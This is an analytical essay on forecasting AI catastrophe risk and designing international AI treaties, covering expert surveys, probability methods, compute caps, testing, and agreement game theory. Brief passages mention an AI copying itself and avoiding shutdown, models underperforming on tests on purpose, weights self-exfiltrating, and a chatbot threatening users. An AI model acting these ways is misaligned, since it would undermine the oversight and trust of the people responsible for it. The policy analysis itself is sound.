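The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic thought this only 1% likely, but would have raised their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

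Such figures are small because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Anyone who is nearly certain must therefore expect to stay nearly certain. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% saw more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, the average would already be above 0.1%, and the sceptic should raise the estimate now.

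Other events that get a lot of attention would have changed hardly anyone's estimate of the danger. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the median sceptic thought more likely than the median concerned participant did (20% against 10%). The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be slightly lower if it happened. The mathematical results of 2026, though remarkable, are therefore evidence on a question that neither group thought important to the danger. Each group expected to learn more from whether people it trusted had changed their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were researchers who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

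### The newest surveys

Larger surveys have problems of their own. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2018 survey put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at mental work) at 2061, and a 2023 survey put it at 2047. The shift could be a response to real progress, or it could be habit, since forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

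The wording of a question can change people's estimates of risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, with a different set of example probabilities, the median was about 750,000 times lower. Wording presumably affects experts less, but they may not be immune.

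To track how individuals change their minds, the Institute now questions the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved a year after the paper.

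Even this project had trouble wording its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after criticism from readers, because one question about scenarios for AI progress had asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict. Their answers were therefore not simply the probabilities they gave each scenario.

By spring 2026 the panel expected more from AI than it had nine months earlier. On its ten-point scale for rating technologies, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the likely date if they did. That date is 24 years ahead, as the 2047 forecast was in 2023. The two forecasts use different definitions, but the equal gap gives some support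 to people who suspect that experts habitually place AGI about the same number of years away.

The last two rows of the table come from the panel's next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), slow progress means that AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by then. The fivefold difference between 2% and 10% suggests that people disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. However, panellists who agreed on the speed still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

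Respondents agreed far more about smaller harms. The survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the same loss as in GovAI's blackout scenario. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates than experts, but here their median was 70%. Members of the public gave 35%.

### The case against using these numbers

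Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely at all on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They start from the political principle that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that an estimate has no authority unless someone can explain where it came from. They think a forecaster has only three ways to explain one.

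One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such an extinction would be unlike any past event. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted theory, which can work even for unprecedented events. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects an impact's size to its frequency and damage. But there is no agreed model of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

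The remaining source of disagreement is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a chart. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation of the sort anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's good record on other questions is no reason to trust their forecasts of rare events. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly, this floor changes only about one forecast in a hundred, and its effect on the score for each of those forecasts is tiny compared with the effect of luck. It would take about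 a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

The thought experiment is convincing for very small probabilities but less so for large ones. Someone who assigned a 25% chance to each of a thousand events that really had a 0.1% chance would expect 250 of them to happen and see about one, so the mistake would be obvious. The same mistake about AI would go unnoticed because there aren't a thousand similar events to check, so the argument from track records depends on the earlier argument about missing comparisons.

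Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, which discourages very low estimates. However, both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, which is the one error that researchers have been able to measure. A forecaster could underestimate AI capabilities and still overestimate the risk of extinction.

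A defender of forecasting might answer that governments have to act on some view of the odds, so they should state it. *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Harvard Kennedy School's account of a panel with two organisers of the tournament, Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, describes likelihoods as useful whenever people must decide under uncertainty and can update as information arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as AI's economic effects, where results keep coming in, but they object that hardly any relevant information arrives about extinction.

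Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion is more open to attack. They want governments to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to make matters worse. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible principle for a liberal state, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is small. A government that fears what its rival is building may well put the burden of proof on the rival.

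Another reader pointed out that both sides lack a baseline for AI risk. An asteroid estimate describes what happens if nobody intervenes, but AI companies already work on keeping their systems controllable so that they will sell. A forecaster who says 10% may be assuming strict regulation or none, so a negotiator can't tell from that figure how much a treaty would reduce the risk.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

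Narayanan and Kapoor would stop using numerical estimates of the risk, while Lohn (2026) proposes asking for more of them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he argues that a single P(doom) (slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse) mixes together two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. He thinks ignorance is by far the larger part for AI.

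A six-sided die has one face with a star, two blank faces, and three hidden faces that may or may not have stars. At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden faces.

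Lohn records this as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out.

Suppose two advisers each tell a negotiator that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.25. The first assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to safety and 0 to ignorance, and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) is 0.25. The second assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to safety and 0.996 to ignorance, and 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) is also 0.25. A negotiator who hears only "25%" can't tell which view an adviser holds. The first adviser thinks the relevant evidence has been gathered and most of it points to safety, so the plausibility of catastrophe is only 0.25. More research would add little, and the parties could go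 straight to bargaining over how much they would give up to avoid a one-in-four chance. The second adviser has almost no evidence in either direction, so the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997, and a few solid findings could push the probability close to zero or close to one.

The second adviser's 0.25 depends on the convention of leaving ignorance out of the calculation. If you instead divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second adviser's figure rises to 0.499, while the first adviser's stays at 0.25.

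People who seem to disagree may also agree on more than they realise. Lohn shows that the starting medians from the 2023 project, 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned participants, could rest on the same degree of belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned participants [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and differ on the case against it, which they could investigate together. Lohn doubts the groups thought this, given the reasons they offered. The concerned participants probably saw more evidence for catastrophe, and the sceptics more against it.

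The method becomes less tidy when it combines several experts' judgments. If one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe and 0.85 to safety, and another assigns 0.2 and 0.8, multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. A treaty body could therefore make catastrophe look about eight times as plausible by choosing Yager's rule over Dempster's.

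Both rules also assume that the experts bring independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends a different method, which gives a result between their individual estimates. He concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes, and that people may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had more practice with probability.

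He suggests that governments keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. As of May 2026, he knew of no study that had explored belief and plausibility for AI risk.

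## Choosing measures when harm and remedy are both uncertain

Two governments could agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about what to do, because they would also have to judge how well each remedy works and whether a poorly chosen one could cause harm. The evidence on how well remedies work is thin too. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well these work over the long term.

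### What four measures would do

A compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model, mainly targets loss of control and racing. It does less about misuse, since attackers can use models already on sale. No group of states has imposed one, so the only evidence for it is indirect and comes from the link between compute and capability. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) saw no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds then in US and EU rules, which only triggered duties such as reporting.

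A cap could backfire in several ways. By slowing AI, it may also slow safety research, because researchers learn how to control AI partly by studying powerful systems and hope to use such systems as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument, although it opposes racing. States that expect a cap might also stockpile chips, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit could push developers towards algorithms that get more out of small training runs. Those algorithms would also help anyone training a model in secret.

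Testing before release is suited to preventing misuse and accidents, because evaluators may find a dangerous ability or a fault before customers get the model. It comes too late if developers lose control of a system in the laboratory. It also misses some ordinary faults. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

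A model may do badly on a test on purpose, so testing could give a government false confidence in a model it would otherwise have watched closely. Companies that test thoroughly may also lose customers to rivals that don't, which is an argument for testing jointly. Many states would have little to build on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that fewer than 40% of the countries it assesses have reasonably stable arrangements for testing and auditing AI systems.

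Security for model weights protects against states and criminals who could not build a powerful model but could steal one. The same barriers might stop a model from copying itself out of the laboratory. Barnett explains that theft matters so much because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and because the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

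It's hard to tell whether such security works. A company that knows of no theft may have good defences, or nobody capable may have tried, or the thief may have left no trace. Tight security also makes the danger harder for outsiders to understand, because it keeps out independent researchers as well as thieves. Bengio and colleagues note that models with openly published weights may let more researchers study highly capable systems, though nobody can withdraw such a model once it is published.

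Incident reporting helps with harms that start small and recur, such as accidents and common kinds of misuse. It can prevent the first catastrophe of a new kind only by revealing milder cases beforehand. Several jurisdictions now have reporting frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too new to judge. About a quarter of the countries covered in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* have reasonably stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

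Reporting rules can also discourage people from writing things down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice warning companies about internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a design fault, because an opposing lawyer may read them to a jury. They conclude that the law should require documentation, since companies will otherwise avoid it. A rule that punished every reported incident would presumably strengthen the incentive to keep quiet.

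### How a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on compute. If software efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, then *t* years after the parties sign, a cap of *C* permits a model that would have needed *C* × *g*ᵗ of compute at signing. To hold the permitted capability steady, the parties would have to divide the cap by *g* every year.

The latest estimate of *g* is among the lowest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four earlier estimates and got 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Half the weight in that figure comes from the compute needed to *run* models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly infers a gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

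A cap limits the compute used to *train* models, and estimates for training are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has central estimates of sixfold and ninefold, depending on the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits that the guess might have been different on another day. The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

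The table applies three of these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Equivalent after 1 year | Equivalent after 3 years | Time until the cap permits 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Tadepalli) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 60 (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 13 to 14 months |

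At a rate of tenfold a year, the cap would drift by a factor of ten between annual reviews. Meeting every two months would reduce the drift between reviews to about 1.5-fold, but few governments seem likely to renegotiate the cap six times a year.

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, which leaves researchers with few data points, and partly because the estimates measure different things. For a treaty, the catch-up rate seems to be the relevant measure, because the parties want to know how soon someone could build a known dangerous capability under the cap. But developers catch up partly by training small models on the outputs of large ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the parties stopped anyone from training larger models, developers would eventually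 run out of better models to copy.

More basically, the formula treats *g* as fixed, when a cap might change it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most measured efficiency gains came from a few changes in design and training, and that the gains are far larger for big training runs than for small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware. If so, much of developers' measured progress depends on growth in training compute, which a cap would stop. One of the four estimates in Tadepalli's pool, about 9% a year, covers only gains that don't depend on scale. At that rate, better algorithms would take nearly eight years to double what a cap permits.

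That would be good news for supporters of a cap, but the evidence is shaky. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results for frontier models are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute.

*g* could also rise if AI systems take over AI research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. With compute and human staff fixed, a factor of 2 is needed to keep progress accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations across the range of published evidence, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this figure as a probability. The model concerns the compute used to run AI systems doing research, which a cap on training would not limit. It doesn't cover shortages of compute for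 training and experiments, which a cap would make worse.

Even an imperfect cap on training compute would slow AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is also growing tenfold a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 50 each year, and a cap would reduce that to 10. The value of the extra time would depend on how the parties used it.

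### One table, different treaties

Suppose negotiators are choosing between no limits, joint testing before release and a compute cap. They consider three possible futures: AI does modest harm, people misuse it on a large scale, or developers lose control of it. The losses below are invented and combine the damage from AI with the benefits lost under each measure, so the cap has a loss of 30 even if AI does only modest harm.

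| Measure | Modest harm | Misuse | Loss of control | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Joint testing | 5 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Compute cap | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

A government that trusts its probabilities can calculate a measure's expected loss by multiplying the loss in each possible future by that future's probability and adding the results. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the expected loss from having no limits is 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.2.

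| Government | Weights (modest harm, misuse, loss of control) | No limits | Joint testing | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | **5.2** | 7.5 | 29.8 |
| Wary | 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 15 | **12** | 29.5 |
| Undecided | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 46.7 | 31.7 | **26.7** |

The relaxed government wants no treaty, the wary one wants testing and the undecided one wants a cap. All three accept the same table of losses, so more research into what each measure does would not resolve their disagreement.

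Under ambiguity, some governments may refuse to assign weights to the possible futures. They could instead choose the measure with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the cap. Or they could choose the measure with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the loss they suffer and the smallest loss they could have had in that future. If developers lose control, a party without limits loses 100 when a cap would have kept the loss to 20, so its regret is 80. The cap also has the smallest maximum regret, at 30.

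Opponents of the cap will quickly find a weakness in each of these rules. The result under equal weights depends on how the futures are divided. If "modest harm" is split into slow and fast versions with the same losses, and each of the four futures gets a weight of one quarter, testing has an average loss of 25 and the cap 27.5, so the rule favors testing. The worst-loss rule ignores likelihood, so it recommends the cap even if the chance of losing control is one in a billion. And if a government leaves loss of control off the list because it seems too fanciful, both the worst-loss rule and the regret rule recommend testing, so someone still has to judge which dangers are plausible enough to include, even when a rule doesn't use probabilities.

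The case for the cap also depends heavily on the 20 in the loss-of-control column, which assumes that the cap works. If erosion of the cap raises that loss above 35, testing is the better choice under equal weights. Above 40, testing is also better under the regret rule, while the cap remains the choice under the worst-loss rule up to 70. So two governments that are equally afraid of losing control and use the same rule may still choose different measures, because one believes efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the other believes it grows 60-fold.

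### Acting early or waiting

The table assumes that the parties choose once, but in practice they can wait for more evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to respond in time.

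The value of waiting depends on what a government would learn and what it could no longer undo. Suppose the three governments can wait a year, after which they will know for certain which future they are in. If it is loss of control, they will be too late to act and will lose 100 whatever they do. The relaxed government expects to lose 3.6 by waiting and 5.2 with its best choice today, so it waits. The wary government also waits, because it expects to lose 10 by waiting and 12 with its best choice today. The undecided government expects to lose 40 by waiting and 26.7 with a cap today, so it wants to sign now.

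Tests and incidents have settled little so far, so it would be surprising if one more year of them settled everything. If misuse also did its full damage of 40 during that year, the wary government's expected loss from waiting would rise to 15, and it would prefer to start testing at once. The Federation of American Scientists advises governments to ask of any proposal whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible, and whether they can collect it faster.

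Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to identify which changes governments could not reverse. He classes algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible. Since the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it, he wants governments to act now to keep the option of restraint, which he thinks would cost relatively little. This is a sensible way to treat irreversible harm, but a government that opposes restraint has reason to hesitate because, as Barnett says, the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is largely the same as that for halting it.

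Rules can also be hard to reverse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early choices about governance can commit later governments to a course they struggle to change. A bad treaty is still easier to undo than the publication of a model, because states can amend or abandon a treaty, with some political difficulty, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model.

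The precautionary principle offers a general answer to the dilemma. In the mild form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the proposed treaties, take this stronger position on AI and want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Luca Righetti, whose work the review also discusses, assumes instead that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it.

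Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that the strong form forbids everything, because every option, including inaction, carries risks. For example, if a compute cap might slow safety research or delay medical discoveries, its supporters can't prove it safe, and the principle would forbid the cap as well as the models. The mild form avoids this objection but gives much less guidance. Under it, governments can't use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they still have to work out which measures are cost-effective, and they disagree about that.

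Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm would be severe. The company therefore prepares for some risks now and defers others until more is known about the relevant capabilities. Deferring is safer if AI improves without sudden jumps, as DeepMind expects when inputs such as compute grow steadily. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development within months has less reason to rely on advance warning.

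### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Much of the argument about timing has concerned how much evidence is enough. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because laws made without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers had established the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

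Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. And a record of safe operation can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

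They also compare calls for more evidence with the way tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation, and point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't show that the paper's argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is weaker for some AI risks than for others. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the companies disputed it. For loss of control, much of the evidence one would want doesn't exist yet.

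Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by capping compute. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures, and in February 2025 found that, of seven jurisdictions, only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents.

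The distinction also explains why people can reject a compute threshold for one purpose and accept it for another. Setting the threshold too low makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork if it decides who must register a model, but could deprive the world of a great deal of useful AI if it is a cap.

The two sides are closer on process rules than the tone of their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency, a registry of capable models and the reporting of harmful incidents, though Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role in most of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, also recommends reporting systems that generate evidence. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to impose substantive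 limits before that evidence comes in.

Casper and colleagues had domestic regulators in mind when they called the downside of registration practically negligible. The downside would be larger between rival states, because each government would learn from a register of unreleased models what the other is building and roughly how far along it is.

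## When not knowing who wins and loses helps agreement

No court can compel governments to keep a treaty, so it lasts only if they continue to want it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without being compelled. The main obstacle is free-riding, in which a state stays outside the treaty and benefits from the other states' restraint without restraining itself.

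Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, uses a simple model of pollution to work out how many states will join an agreement to stop polluting. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten states gains 1 by polluting, and that each state's pollution causes every state, itself included, a loss of 0.3. A state acting alone pollutes, because it gains 1 and loses only 0.3. If three states agreed to stop, each would give up 1 and avoid losses of only 0.9, so three are too few. If four agreed, each would give up 1 and avoid losses of 1.2. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then go back to polluting. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would carry on without it, and it would gain 1 and lose only 0.3. The agreement therefore settles at four members, each 0.2 better off than with no agreement, while the six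 outsiders are each 1.2 better off.

If the damage were 0.06 instead of 0.3, and there were enough states, 17 would join and each would gain only 0.02. So agreements in this model are large only when little is at stake and each member gains little. Some economists get larger agreements by assuming that the whole treaty collapses as soon as one party leaves, which would keep a fifth member from leaving. Kolstad doubts that this threat of collapse is credible, because the remaining four would be better off continuing the treaty.

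### Signing behind a veil

In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that ignorance can make agreement easier. People who choose a constitution without knowing what position they will hold under it tend to pick rules they could accept whatever that position turns out to be. The political scientist Oran Young applied this "veil of uncertainty" to environmental treaties. He suggested that states may agree more readily before they know which of them will gain or lose.

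Suppose three states are considering a restraint that succeeds only if all three join. Each would lose 4 units by joining. If the restraint succeeds, one state will receive a benefit of 9 units, another 6 and the third nothing, but no state knows which benefit it will get. Each expects a benefit of 5, the average of the three, so each expects a net gain of 1 and joins.

Now suppose a study reveals the benefits before they sign. The state with no benefit would lose 4 by joining, so it refuses, and the agreement fails unless the other two compensate it. They would gain 5 and 2, or 7 together, so paying the loser at least 4 leaves them at most 3 to share.

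The three states sign because none of them knows which will lose. If the study comes out a year later and the treaty allows withdrawal, the loser will leave unless leaving has serious consequences or the others are willing to compensate it. The example also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A government that especially fears losing 4 might reject the treaty despite an expected gain of 1.

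No state can free-ride in this example, because the restraint fails unless all three join. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) allows for free-riding. In its model, three countries each choose how far to cut pollution. Every unit cut benefits all three, though not equally, and each country bears the cost of its own cuts. Countries that cooperate choose the cuts that are best for their group, while a country outside the group chooses what is best for itself. The table gives the payoffs when a unit of cuts is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a country, and a country's cost is half the square of its cuts.

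| Benefit to the country per unit cut | All three cooperate | It leaves, the other two continue | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 54 | 51 | 29 |

When all three cooperate, each cuts 6 units (the sum of the three benefits) at a cost of 18. Together they cut 18 units, which are worth only 18 to the country with the smallest benefit, so its net benefit is zero. If it knows this, it leaves. The other two won't cooperate either, because the country with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 from a two-member agreement and 10 without one. The total net benefit for the three countries falls from 54 to 29.

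If the three countries negotiate before they know their benefits, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit and a payoff of 18, and all of them join. Na and Shin conclude that countries should start talks early, while they still look alike, and that better scientific information may do harm. But a country that left before learning its benefits would also expect 18, so the full agreement survives only if an indifferent country chooses to join, and any small disadvantage to membership would break it.

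Payments can also substitute for uncertainty by keeping all three parties in the agreement after they learn their benefits. Each party must receive at least what it would get by leaving. Those amounts total 51, so the 54 from full cooperation is enough to cover them.

### When learning helps

Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in a paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extend the model to any number of countries and vary what the countries don't know. With four or more countries, only three join an agreement even when none of them knows who will benefit. If countries learn who benefits before they join, and make no payments to each other, only the two with the most to gain cooperate. The next table compares the countries' total payoff when they learn before joining with their total payoff when they never learn.

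| What countries don't know | Effect of learning without payments | Effect of learning with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | Harms | None with 3 countries, harms with 4 to 9, helps with 10 or more |
| How large the benefit is, when all share it equally | Helps | Helps (nobody needs a payment) |
| Who bears the highest costs | Harms with up to 7 countries, helps with 8 or more | Helps |

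Learning helps in the second row because, without it, countries cut too much when the benefit turns out small and too little when it turns out large. These mistakes don't cancel out, since each further cut costs more than the last. In the first row, payments let countries gain from their differences. Countries that act alone make very unequal cuts even though their costs are the same, which wastes money. Members of an agreement can even out their cuts, and only they share the savings. The more the countries differ, the more they save, and with nine or more countries these savings can hold together agreements with more than three members.

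*The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013) calls the conditions under which ignorance helps the exception. *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita, 2005) finds that once countries can pay each other, it matters little whether they sign before or after learning who wins and loses. How the others respond when one country leaves matters more. If they all go back to acting alone, payments can keep every country in the agreement, whether they sign before or after learning. If the others keep cooperating, an agreement that includes every country fails when there are four or more, even if they sign before learning.

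Kolstad looks at uncertainty about a danger that all states share. Suppose the damage in the pollution example is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.48, with 0.3 as the average. States that know the true figure before joining form an agreement of nine or three members, six on average. States that never find out act on the average and form an agreement of four. If they join first and find out before deciding whether to pollute, the only stable agreement has three members. Learning can also make the agreement larger if the serious case is unlikely enough.

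The number of members is a poor measure of success, though. If the damage is 0.48, there are three members and each gains 0.44, while if it is 0.12, there are nine members but each gains only 0.08.

### States that believe different theories

In all these models, every state has the same beliefs. Real governments may have different theories of how the world works, and two governments can sign an agreement that each expects to benefit from but that harms both.

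Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree on the True Model*, tested this with ten leading models of the world economy. The models disagreed about basic questions, such as whether looser monetary policy in one country raises or lowers output in another. They considered all 1,000 combinations of the model the US government believed, the model the other rich countries believed, and the model that was true. In each combination, the two sides bargained over monetary policy.

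Governments that trusted different economic models could usually find a package that both sides liked, even if neither understood why the other accepted it. For example, a US government that trusted the Federal Reserve's model and partners that trusted the OECD's would agree to expand the money supply together. Under three of the other models, this would leave both sides worse off. The table shows the effects of coordination for every combination of models.

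| | Gains | Losses | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 546 | 321 | 133 |
| Other rich countries | 539 | 327 | 134 |

Even these counts are generous, because they include 100 combinations in which the US government happens to believe the true model and so can't lose by its own choice of bargain. If all 100 were gains, coordination helped the United States in 446 of the other 900, slightly under half.

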